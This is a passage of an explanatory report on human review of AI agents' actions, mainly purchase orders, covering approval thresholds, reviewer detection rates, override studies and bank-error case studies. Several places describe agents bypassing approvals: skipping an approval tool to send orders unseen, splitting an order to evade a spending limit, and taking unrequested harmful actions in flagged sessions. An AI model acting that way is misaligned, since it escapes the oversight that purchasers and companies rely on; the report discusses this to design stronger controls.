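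An approval can also depend on the agent asking for it. In Oracle's *Tutorial* on adding human approval, developers build the approval as a tool and modify the agent to call it. If the agent also has a tool that sends orders, and that tool doesn't check for approval, the agent can skip the approval call and send an order nobody has seen. Pan and Hou put the check in the software that runs the tools. That software suspends a risky request, saves its details and continues only after someone approves, whatever the agent does.

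Microsoft is more cautious in its documentation and tells purchasers to review every email, and everything the agent has extracted from it, before relying on the information. The agent sends follow-up emails by itself only if an administrator has turned on that setting, and Microsoft recommends turning it on only after a long period of reviewing drafts. Microsoft tested the agent on demonstration data before releasing the preview, so a customer has to find out how well it handles emails from the customer's own suppliers.

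SAP has published less detail. According to SAP's product page *Production Planning and Operations Agent*, the agent checks materials, capacity and scheduling for a production order, the planner approves the order, and the agent then releases it to the factory. SAP did not describe any approval settings in its announcement of eleven assistants for purchasing and other spending in 2026. If an agent creates ordinary purchase orders in the ERP system, the customer's existing release strategies should apply to them, but the customer would be wise to test this.

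### How many changes companies let software accept

SourceDay (2026), which sells purchasing software to manufacturers and distributors, reports that its software identified 597,000 supplier-proposed changes to existing orders as eligible for automatic handling. The software carried out 52,000 of them, or 9%, without human intervention. Customers, who spend $20 billion a year through the system, set the tolerances.

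The most common recommendations were to accept changes to dates in the near term, delays of less than seven days, deliveries less than fourteen days early, price decreases, and small price increases within the tolerance. SourceDay reports that customers settled automated changes about 30 hours faster. It does not say how many automated changes turned out to be wrong, or why the other 545,000 were not automated. Purchasers may have disagreed with the recommendations, or customers may not have switched on automation for those changes.

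Problems can occur even within these tolerances. The pump maker has 60 seals in stock, enough for two days of assembly, so a six-day delay could stop the line. A tolerance in days would be safer if it depended on how many days of stock the company had left. A price decrease may mean the supplier has substituted a cheaper seal.

### How people respond to a limit

When people know a spending limit, some keep their purchases just below it. The best evidence comes from governments, whose purchasing rules change at fixed contract values.

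*Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) studied a Czech reform that let officials choose which firms to invite to bid for contracts below certain values. After the reform, contracts bunched just below the new thresholds, and this manipulation was associated with a threefold increase in the probability that a contract went to a firm with anonymous owners. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2021) also found bunching below the value at which stricter rules apply to US federal contracts. But Carril concluded that the rules prevented only modest waste compared with the cost of compliance, and that the threshold should be considerably higher.

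So bunching is evidence that people avoid a rule, but not that the purchases below it are bad. Studies of what officials do with their freedom disagree:

- In Italy, Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2018), in *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*, compared public works just above and just below the value at which an open auction became compulsory. Below it, the same firms won repeatedly more often, but the results were no worse and may have been better.
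- Baltrunaite and colleagues (2021), in *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement*, studied a reform that gave Italian officials more freedom over municipal works between 2009 and 2013. More contracts went to politically connected firms, and the winners were less productive. The harm was concentrated in the weaker public agencies.

Comparisons of contracts above and below a threshold are less reliable if officials deliberately move contracts below it, because the two groups then differ in more than the rules. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem with an experiment that gave some of 600 purchasing officers in Punjab, Pakistan, more authority to buy without their monitors' approval. These officers paid 9% less for goods of the same quality. The savings were larger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until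 the end of the financial year.

The experiment is the strongest of these studies, and it suggests that removing a slow approval can save money. It concerned officers whose approvers often caused delays, so it is weak evidence about a company whose purchasing manager answers within the hour. None of the studies involved AI agents. An agent has no relatives to favor among the suppliers, but if it is told to obtain 6,000 seals and the system rejects the order as too large, splitting the order is an obvious way to finish the task.

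A company can look for bunching by counting its orders in bands of equal width. If it finds 90 orders between €9,000 and €10,000, only 10 between €10,000 and €11,000, and about 40 in each of the bands further away, people or agents are probably avoiding the limit. Somebody should read the orders, though, because there may be an ordinary cause, such as a popular machine that costs €9,900. It also helps to review a random 5% of orders below the limit, which gives a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of reviewing at least one of the thirty €9,000 orders.

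### Setting and revising a threshold

A company's first spending threshold is usually a guess. To improve it, the company needs to record each order's value, the triggers it set off, the reviewer's decision, any correction and the outcome. It also needs to review a random sample of orders below the threshold, because it could otherwise miss the mistakes in them.

Suppose the pump maker reviews everything above €10,000 and examines a sample of the rest thoroughly enough to find nearly every mistake. After a year it has these invented results:

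| Order value | Orders examined | Wrong | Average avoidable loss | Value of a routine check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under €2,000 | 400 | 4 (1%) | €500 | €4 |
| €2,000 to €10,000 | 300 | 6 (2%) | €1,500 | €24 |
| €10,000 to €50,000 | 400 | 4 (1%) | €6,000 | €48 |

The last column multiplies the error rate by the loss and by a detection rate of 80%. With a check costing €15, these estimates support lowering the company's threshold to €2,000. But six mistakes in 300 orders are compatible with a true error rate from about 0.7% to 4.3%, a range that includes the break-even rate of 1.25% for this band. It would be sensible to enlarge the sample before giving purchasers so many more orders to review.

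The averages also don't show differences within a band. If three of the four mistakes below €2,000 were orders with a changed unit, the company should review those orders and let the other small ones through without review. Before it switches on a new trigger, it can run the trigger on last year's orders and count the mistakes and the correct orders it would have stopped. After a change to the agent's model or instructions, the company should review a larger sample of orders for a while.

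A review can be worth its cost even when purchasers almost never reject anything, though companies are often tempted to drop it. By the break-even rule, the check pays if the share of orders that reviewers rightly stop, p × d, is above c ÷ L. For orders that would cost €44,000 to undo, this threshold is 15 ÷ 44,000, or about one in 2,900. A thousand approvals without a rejection are weak evidence against the review, because a check that just breaks even would produce such a run 71% of the time. It would take about 8,800 approvals in a row to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the reviewers stop too few mistakes to justify the cost.

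Reviewers who rarely reject an order may be missing mistakes, in which case the company should improve the review before it considers dropping it. They may also be correcting mistakes that the log doesn't show. If a purchaser phones a colleague, corrects the quantity and then clicks "approve", the log records only an approval. And some people take more care with an order because they know that someone will check it, so the error rate may rise once the review is gone. The company can test whether the review prevents mistakes by removing it for a randomly chosen half of low-risk orders and comparing the mistakes in the two halves.

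## What human reviewers catch, miss and make worse

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that a purchaser stops 80% of wrong orders and leaves correct ones as they are. Real reviewers may stop far fewer. They may also override the system when it was right, by changing a quantity, price or forecast that needed no change. The value of reviewing one order is therefore:

p × d × L − (1 − p) × h × H − c

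As before, p is the error rate, d the detection rate, L the avoidable loss and c the cost of a check. The new terms are h, the share of correct orders that the reviewer makes worse, and H, the average cost per order made worse.

Suppose 1% of the pump maker's orders are wrong and the average avoidable loss is €2,200. A purchaser who stops 80% of the wrong orders saves €17.60 per order reviewed, slightly more than the €15 each review costs. If the purchaser also spoils one correct order in 20, at €300 each, that costs another €14.85 per order reviewed, and the company would be better off without the review.

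Experiments with AI agents have mostly measured d. Studies of forecasters, merchants and store managers go back further and have mostly measured how overrides affect accuracy or profit.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code is a programming agent that can ask its user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with it in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not why. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

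The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while an automated check stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that drop may be because people who click quickly get through more requests, so they make up more of the late-session data.

The testers would have added little as a second check. They stopped only six of the 116 commands that the automated check let through, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the automated check alone. If their mistakes had been independent of the software's, they would have stopped about 16. People might do better if they saw only the few commands the software classified with low confidence, but the experiment did not test that.

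If reviewers catch 80% of wrong orders, checking the seal order before the supplier confirms it is worthwhile only if at least one order in 2,350 is wrong. At a detection rate of 13.6%, at least one in 400 must be wrong, and at 5%, at least one in about 150.

Anthropic also published usage data showing that its customers approve 97% of the product's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone is not a sign of carelessness. It is more worrying given the experiment and the customers' settings, which let some actions go around the checkpoint. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written their own standing permission for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests.

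The same customers reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. They may reject a plan because they have thought of something to add, so the figure doesn't measure the share of mistakes they find. But it suggests that people engage more with a plan than with the fortieth request of the afternoon. This partly supports the earlier suggestion that a planner should approve the plan and software should check each order against it.

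These results call for caution for several reasons. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the outcome, since customers who let the agent run uninterrupted get more work out of it. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and the work was coding rather than enterprise planning.

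Data from real use point in the same direction but are weaker evidence. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

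### Rules that users write in advance

People who tire of approving individual requests could decide once, in advance, what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email, travel and errands. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, including buying $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass.

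One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, an AI model let eight actions through and passed ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group first chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model sorts first | Rules in advance |
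|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approved the insurance when asked | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Approved the lounge pass when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The group that set rules did worst. After statistical adjustment, the share of unrequested actions it stopped was 20.1 percentage points lower than in the group asked to approve every action. This was mainly because people avoided committing themselves in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when the action came up, and they usually said yes. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

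It is unclear why people who had just written rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules already protected them. The groups also weren't fully comparable, because the experimenter recruited extra participants for the rules group later. The smaller gap between the rules group and the group with the sorting model was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

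The middle column is the most relevant to the triggers in the previous section. The sorting model flagged every unrequested action for human review, but participants still approved 46% of them. A company that improves its triggers without checking how reviewers handle the flagged orders could see little benefit.

Reviewers in this experiment did much better than Anthropic's testers, although none of the three groups did well. Seven of the 18 actions they reviewed were unrequested, whereas the testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. The approval requests were also in plain language. But "unrequested" is a looser standard than "dangerous", since somebody who approves $12 of travel insurance may simply want it.

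### What practitioners say about their own reviewing

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents' permission requests and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee who read every request called it exhausting, and another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent.

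In one study, 48% of participants said they read carefully, but in another study, with different participants, people stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Asking purchasers whether they check orders properly is therefore unlikely to give a usable detection rate.

The survey is more useful for showing what makes people look harder. About 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 64% said the same about unexpected requests. In purchasing, these instincts would work much like a trigger for new suppliers or items, so reviewers would probably miss the 500 boxes of seals.

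### Planners who change too much

People who review forecasts, by contrast, often change them. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain, where staff could adjust forecasts produced by software. The companies were a retailer, a food company, a pharmaceutical company and a maker of cleaning products. On average, staff adjusted 75% of forecasts, and at the food company 91%. The pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

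Outside the retailer, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. That average conceals large differences:

- Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy. Small ones made little difference and sometimes did harm.
- Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones. More than a third of upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, as when software forecasts 300 pumps, a planner raises this to 330 and the company sells 290.
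- Had the companies allowed only downward adjustments, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points instead of 3.6.

Fildes and Goodwin attribute the first pattern to the nerve it takes to make a big change. A planner will have to explain the change if it goes wrong, and so tends to have a good reason for it. Small changes seemed to be more a way for forecasters to show they were doing their job. Fildes and Goodwin attribute the second pattern to optimism, especially about promotions. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) also found this bias towards optimism in a fuller statistical analysis of the same companies.

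At the retailer, upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But its forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, and calling that a forecast. If an agent or planning run treated such a number as expected sales and then added safety stock, it would allow for unusually high demand twice.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the items. Large downward adjustments again did best. The paper found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information the software lacked, and they often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues.

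The same human reviewer can accept too much in one task and change too much in another, depending on what the task rewards. Someone interrupted by a permission request can get back to work fastest by approving it, while a planner whose job is to review forecasts may seem to have contributed nothing if they change none. Volume also matters. The retailer's four forecasters had over 26,000 forecasts a week and adjusted only about 8% of them. A purchaser with a short queue of planned orders and an editable quantity field will probably behave more like the food company's forecasters than like a programmer clicking through requests.

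### Overrides and profit

The best evidence comes from companies that randomised whether people could intervene and then measured profit, because a more accurate forecast does not always earn more money. Kesavan and Kushwaha ran such an experiment in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), at a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, although they raised it for products with growing sales and lowered it for mature and declining ones.

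A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele let merchants change the forecast that an inventory algorithm used to calculate stock levels. Profitability was 4.92% higher than with no human involvement.

The experiments suggest, but don't establish, that people should correct the inputs and leave the calculation to the software. No one compared correcting inputs with correcting outputs side by side, and the experiments may have differed in other ways, such as the quality of the algorithm. Still, the idea is plausible, because a merchant may know that demand for a part is about to rise without being good at turning that into quantities. It also fits the earlier case for checking the forecast rather than each purchase order.

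The gain was also very uneven. The second experiment covered 17,476 items and 24 merchants. According to Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix, the 20% of items with the highest gross margin accounted for 97% of the overall benefit, partly because they brought in 83% of the margin. For items between the tenth and fortieth percentiles, adjustments slightly reduced profit. Among established products with low margins, merchants changed about 79% of items with no measurable benefit.

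Growth products again stood out, as merchants' changes cut their squared forecast error by about 61% but left it practically unchanged for established products. Only 521 of the 17,476 items were growth products, so a company could give them close attention at modest cost.

### Sorting good overrides from bad ones

The online fashion retailer Zalando tried to predict which overrides of its pricing software would do harm. The software sets a discount for each product in each country, and category managers can override it. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) ranked proposed overrides by how much the software predicted profit margin would differ between its own price and the manager's.

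The first experiment took the lowest-ranked half of overrides, covering about 33,000 products in 12 countries, and blocked a random share of them for 15 days without the managers' knowledge. Without the overrides, prices were 30% higher, revenue was 60% lower and profit was 237% higher. The profit increase is less dramatic than it sounds, because profit on these products was probably close to zero to begin with. Fifteen days is also a short period for fashion, since unsold stock still has to be sold eventually, perhaps at a deeper discount.

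The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every override in the test group. Revenue on the affected products fell by 38%, with no statistically reliable change in profit. The average again combined two groups with different results. Blocking the better-ranked half of overrides reduced profit, while blocking the worse half seemed to increase it, though not by a statistically reliable amount.

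The managers had knowledge of fashion trends that the software lacked. Their main weakness was setting one discount for all countries, because nobody could consider each market separately at that scale. Zalando also had pricing managers approve the overrides, in batches of up to thousands of products. They looked only at whether the overall discount fitted the country's limits, so this second check could not have caught a bad price on a single product.

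Zalando's approach suggests that a company should treat a person's change as another action that may need review. If a planner raises the June order from 500 seals to 900, software can compare both figures with the pump schedule and prompt the planner for a reason before the change takes effect. But software that uses its own forecast to rank overrides by predicted value will undervalue those based on information it lacks.

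### Why people override

Software that recommended clearance prices raised revenue by almost 6% in a trial at the clothing chain Zara, but managers often ignored its recommendations after the full launch in 2010. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) analysed seven clearance sales and found that managers still priced to clear stock out of habit, although their goal was revenue. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week that the stock would last raised the probability of an override by 2.3%.

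Each additional price to set increased departures from the software's prices by 6.8%. Franchise managers with more prices to set, however, showed a weak tendency to follow the software more. A heavier workload can therefore make people rely more on their own habits or accept everything, so a company can't assume that busy purchasers will err only by approving too much.

Zara then showed managers the revenue measure that the software was maximising, which had no significant effect. Adding a reference point, so that managers could tell whether a figure was good, raised the share of recommendations that franchises followed by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4%, and revenue rose too.

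Store managers also override the timing of orders. Bauer Human-Centered AI Lab (2022) summarises a study of an automatic reordering system in which managers put off recommended orders, rushed to place orders that the system had not recommended, and increased the recommended quantities. Measures of how far people change a quantity would miss the first two, for example when a purchaser sends the seal order a week late without changing the quantity.

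Companies can also use overrides to find where their software is wrong. Packers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba's warehouses departed from the software's packing instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed the work on average. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* separates two causes. Some packers had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution, while others wanted to avoid a complicated one. In the study's field experiment, a new algorithm that accounted for these departures reduced the share of targeted packages that packers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%, and cut packing time for those packages by 4.5%. If purchasers keep increasing the same order for seals because the supplier's boxes arrive with broken pieces, it is better to add a scrap rate to the planning system.

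### When a person adds value

The appendix by Kesavan and colleagues includes a simple condition for when a person improves a forecast. Let ε be the software's error and η the change that the person makes. Ignoring any constant bias, the variance of the error after the change is:

var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The second term is noise that the person adds. The third is negative if the person tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The change therefore reduces the variance only if:

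cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η)

In the spare-parts experiment, merchants added a variance of about 2,361 and removed about 4,130, so the forecasts improved. But a person with real information can still add more variance than they remove if they overreact to it. Suppose the software forecasts 300 pumps, and a planner hears of a promotion that will sell ten more. If the planner raises the forecast to 340, the error grows from 10 pumps to 30, even though the information was correct and the planner was right to raise the forecast.

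Promotions are the standard example of something people know about and software doesn't, but people also overreact to them. In two experiments in *Information use in supply chain forecasting*, forecasters received a baseline forecast, the average increase from past promotions, and further information about the promotion. They misinterpreted the further information, and it distracted them from the average. A company would do better to have the planner report the promotion and use the past average as the size of the increase, unless there is a specific reason to expect a different effect.

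A problem at a supplier is a clearer case, since the software may have no past average for it. When the seal supplier's machine broke down in the earlier example, the planning systems had only a longer lead time, but a purchaser could have learned by phone that the delay was temporary. This knowledge is most useful if the purchaser enters it in the system with an end date, such as "lead time six weeks until 20 June", because changing one order doesn't affect the next one.

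In *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which uses data from a large retailer, managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding them when there was little past data or when uncertainty was high. This agrees with the results on growth products. Managers made forecasts worse when other parts of the business put pressure on them or when their incentives rewarded something other than accuracy. For example, a salesperson with a bonus for never running out of stock has a reason to raise every forecast, whatever they know about demand.

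For the pump maker, this means asking planners to review the new pump, expensive parts and products with a known event ahead, and leaving the old pump's routine parts to the software unless a trigger fires. The company could also reject quantity changes below, say, 10%, since small changes rarely helped in the companies that Fildes and Goodwin studied. But Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite research in which people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could make small changes to its results. Allowing a few harmless adjustments may therefore be worthwhile if planners would otherwise keep their own spreadsheet.

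None of this applies to plain errors. A planner needs no private knowledge to see that 6,000 seals are too many for 300 pumps. The planner needs only attention and a rough idea of the right number, though long use of automation may weaken both.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It differs from justified trust in a reliable system because it persists when the person has the information to see the mistake. A related effect, anchoring, arises when people see the system's answer before they have formed their own. A purchaser who first works out that June needs about 500 seals will probably question an order for 6,000. One who first opens the agent's completed order starts from 6,000 and the agent's explanation that the supplier now sells by the box.

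Loss of skill develops more slowly. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are for the rare occasion when they have to step in. A purchaser who has approved an agent's orders for three years may no longer know how many seals the factory uses in a month, and one hired last year may never have learned.

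Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents gradually weakens the abilities needed to supervise them. They also point to a possible feedback loop, in which a developer trains an agent on its reviewers' decisions and so treats any mistake a tired reviewer approved as an example of good work.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that companies should keep human reviewers. Nobody can list all the sequences of actions an agent might take, so agents can fail in ways that no test before deployment will cover, and someone has to judge their actions as they happen. The paper blames the current weakness of human review largely on its design. Users have to do their own task while supervising the agent, and information arrives faster than they can read it. The proposed remedies include deliberate pauses at important moments, displays that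 help people catch up when they lose track, training in the signs of fatigue, rotation of reviewers, and regular practice of the underlying task.

This is a reasonable reply to Anthropic's experiment, which tested one poor form of review, a long series of yes-or-no requests. The experiment provides little evidence about how well a purchaser would do when examining five unusual orders a day with the plan beside them. Mitchell and colleagues argue from research in aviation, medicine and other fields that their remedies might work, but they do not measure how many more of the agents' mistakes reviewers would catch with these remedies. Some of the evidence they cite on loss of skill is remote from purchasing, such as an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

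The other difficulty is that rotation, practice and pauses all take time, which companies hope to save by using agents. The pump maker could have a purchaser calculate one order a week by hand before seeing the agent's version. That would keep up some skill and also test the agent, but doing it for every order would mean giving up the automation.

The strongest argument for keeping human reviewers is that they fail differently from software. Software that lacks a relevant fact will make the same mistake every time, while an inattentive person might still notice something odd. Anthropic's experiment, with its six commands out of 116, gives little support for this argument. But all the information needed to judge those commands was on the screen, so the testers had no private knowledge to contribute, whereas purchasers often have some.

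### From coding to purchasing

The general direction of the coding results carries over to purchasing better than the numbers do. In both jobs, reviewers can face a long series of requests, nearly all of them harmless, with a button that lets the work continue. A company whose approvals work this way should expect a detection rate that is well below 80% and falls over the day.

A purchaser reviewing an order has several advantages over a programmer reviewing code. An order has a total, and €240,000 for seals is easier to question than a line of code. The purchaser can compare the order with the plan and last month's order, can call the supplier, and may have to answer for the result. There are also disadvantages. Anthropic used commands that were clearly dangerous, whereas a wrong order usually looks like a right one. A programmer may also learn of a mistake within minutes, while a purchaser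 may not learn of it until the truck arrives four weeks later, and then only if someone connects the delivery with the approval.

An experiment in a working purchasing department would settle much of this. Researchers would add orders with deliberate errors to purchasers' normal queues, such as a changed unit, an extra zero, a duplicate order or a date one month late. Software would block any of these orders that a purchaser approved. The researchers would randomly assign orders to a purchaser alone, software alone, or a purchaser who sees only what the software has flagged. They would also place the incorrect orders at random points in the day, so that a decline in detection over the day could not simply reflect who works fastest.

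The researchers would also have to track the correct orders, which neither Anthropic's comparison nor most studies of approvals do. For each one, they would record whether the purchaser delayed or changed it, and how much the change had cost or saved by the time the goods were used. These records would supply d and h in the formula at the start of this section.

Such a study needs to be fairly large, because the wrong orders must stay rare. If one order in five has a planted error, purchasers will notice and pay more attention than usual. Distinguishing a 60% detection rate from an 80% one with reasonable confidence takes about 80 wrong orders in each group. If one order in 100 is wrong, that means 8,000 orders per group, or two weeks' work for 20 purchasers who each review 40 orders a day. It would take longer in practice, because mistakes by the same purchaser are not independent.

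A single company can learn something useful with much less. If the pump maker plants 20 wrong orders over a few months and its purchasers stop three, the true detection rate is probably between 3% and 38%. The range is wide, but it rules out the 80% the company may have assumed when it designed its approval system.

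## What an approval must show and record

Reviewers can judge only what an approval request shows them. In 2020, three people at Citigroup approved a payment without seeing how much money would leave the bank. In 2022, a Citigroup trader in London saw the correct total of a huge mistaken share sale and clicked "OK" anyway.

### The Revlon payment

In August 2020 Citibank, which administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, had to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. According to the federal district court that later heard the case, the easiest way to do this in the bank's loan software was to enter a repayment of the whole loan and divert the principal to an internal account. Diverting the principal required settings in three fields, but the person who prepared the payment filled in only one.

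Two more people then reviewed the payment. The preparer and the first reviewer worked for Wipro, an Indian outsourcing company, and the final approver was a Citibank manager in Delaware. All three believed that one field was enough to send the principal to the internal account, and the manager's approval noted that it was going there. The software displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank and a prompt to confirm, but it didn't show the amount. A correct payment would have produced the same warning, because the interest was supposed to leave the bank. Citibank sent the lenders about $894 million of its own money along with the interest, and noticed the next day.

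The law firm Choate (2022) reports that lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, while others kept more than $500 million. The district court ruled in February 2021 that those lenders could keep the money. An appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022 because the loan was not yet due and the payment was odd enough to alert the lenders to a mistake, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022). Citibank settled with all ten lenders that December, according to Law360's docket page, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020). The pump maker could not count on a similar ruling, because a supplier who delivers 500 boxes of seals probably has a contract for them.

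### The London share sale

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London firm wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

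The trader then checked a field that normally shows the basket's value. The field's price feed was down that morning, and the software had put −1 in place of the missing price, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

A single window then showed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large financial firms, also investigated. According to its *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which the trader could not override, and the rest were soft. The soft warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and gave no amount because the market data needed to calculate it was missing.

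| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Value field on the order screen | Showed −58,000,000 |
| Soft warnings | The trader overrode them all with one click |
| Hard blocks on single orders | Stopped 58 of 349 orders, worth $248 billion |
| Final confirmation showing about $196 billion | The trader clicked "OK" |
| Automatic checks in the trading system | Rejected 7 orders worth $7 billion and later suspended 242 worth $163 billion |
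| Staff monitoring orders | Did not alert the trader |
| Hard limit on the basket's total | Missing in London, though the New York desk had had one since 2013 |

The trader noticed the error when another system showed a large and growing negative position instead of a positive one, and cancelled the orders 14 minutes after placing them. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. Both regulators concluded that a hard limit on the total would have prevented the incident.

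The final confirmation should most trouble anyone designing an approval, because it showed the correct figure, about 3,400 times the intended sale, and still failed. It gave the trader nothing to compare the figure with, and the trader had just dismissed hundreds of other warnings. A better display might have helped, but this case is also a reason not to rely on a display alone.

### A poor and a good request for the seals

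Approval prompts in coding agents can similarly show a command without its effects. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of such agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that would allow this. In 31 of the reports, such a prompt was part of the cause. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

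One file system holds back an agent's changes and shows the user which files the agent has added, altered, deleted or renamed. Only the user can make the changes permanent. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents that could see the effects of their own commands undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes still had to wait for the user, who might not have noticed the problem.

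A good approval request for the seal order would show what the company is about to buy. If the request listed only the change the agent made ("Unit: pieces to boxes. Reason: supplier now sells by the box."), a purchaser who remembers the supplier's email would have good reason to approve it, because everything listed is true.

| | Poor request | Good request |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Pieces → boxes | 6,000 seals instead of the 500 in the plan; ten months' use |
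| Money | €480 per box | €240,000 instead of €20,000; €241,600 on order with this supplier in total |
| Sources | "Supplier email" | Box of 12: supplier's email of 28 April. Quantity of 500: planning run of 27 April, in pieces |
| If refused | Not shown | No order goes out. Seals run out on 4 June unless a correct order goes out by 4 May |
| Undoing it | Not shown | Free until the supplier confirms, usually within two days; then 20% of the cancelled amount |

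The comparison with the plan gives the information that the London confirmation lacked. Converting boxes to seals helps the purchaser, who knows how many seals go into a pump but may never have thought about boxes. The total for the supplier would also reveal a large purchase that the agent had split into several orders. The line on sources points to the mistake, because it shows that the quantity of 500 comes from a plan that counts pieces, not boxes.

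The last two lines help the purchaser decide what to do when an order looks odd. A purchaser who knows there are several days left can call the supplier first, rather than approve the order for fear of stopping the factory. The request should also offer a way to correct the order to 42 boxes. The London trader could only override the soft warnings or cancel the whole basket, including the sale the firm needed.

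The planning or ERP system should calculate these lines, because an agent that has misread the email will probably repeat the misreading in its summary. But that system may also lack a figure, such as the number of seals in a box, and fill in a wrong value. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes labelling each piece of required evidence as found, empty, failed or out of date, and never turning a failed lookup into a default such as zero. If required evidence is missing, the agent must hold back or pass the case to a person, and name what is missing. For the seals, the request would read "box size unknown, total cannot be calculated", and the purchaser could not approve it until someone supplied the number. The paper illustrates the method with constructed examples and does not test whether it reduces mistakes.

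More information can also make a request worse, as the 711 warnings did. Five lines are manageable for one unusual order, but 40 routine orders would produce 200 lines. The pump maker could use the full request only for orders that a trigger has flagged, put the largest discrepancy first and combine repeated warnings into one.

These recommendations are based on how the two approvals failed and on common sense, not on experiments with purchasers. The pump maker could test them by planting errors in orders and showing half of the wrong orders in each format.

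### Tying the approval to the order

A good request is little use if the agent can send a different order from the one the purchaser approved, or can send one without asking. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a design that prevents both, for actions that nobody can cleanly undo. Applied to the seal order, it works as follows:

1. At the start, a program separate from the agent fixes which version of the company's approval policy applies and which earlier decisions count. The agent cannot change either.
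2. A second program checks the planned steps. Every path that ends in sending the order must pass through the right kind of approval.
3. The purchaser sees a fixed set of evidence and approves, edits or rejects the order. The system stores the evidence, the decision, the purchaser's identity and authority, the policy version and the time in a ledger, a record that allows additions but no changes. It also stores a hash of the order, which is a short code calculated from the contents that changes if they do.
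4. Another component, called the commit adapter, sends the order. It is the only one that holds the credential (a password or digital key) for doing so.

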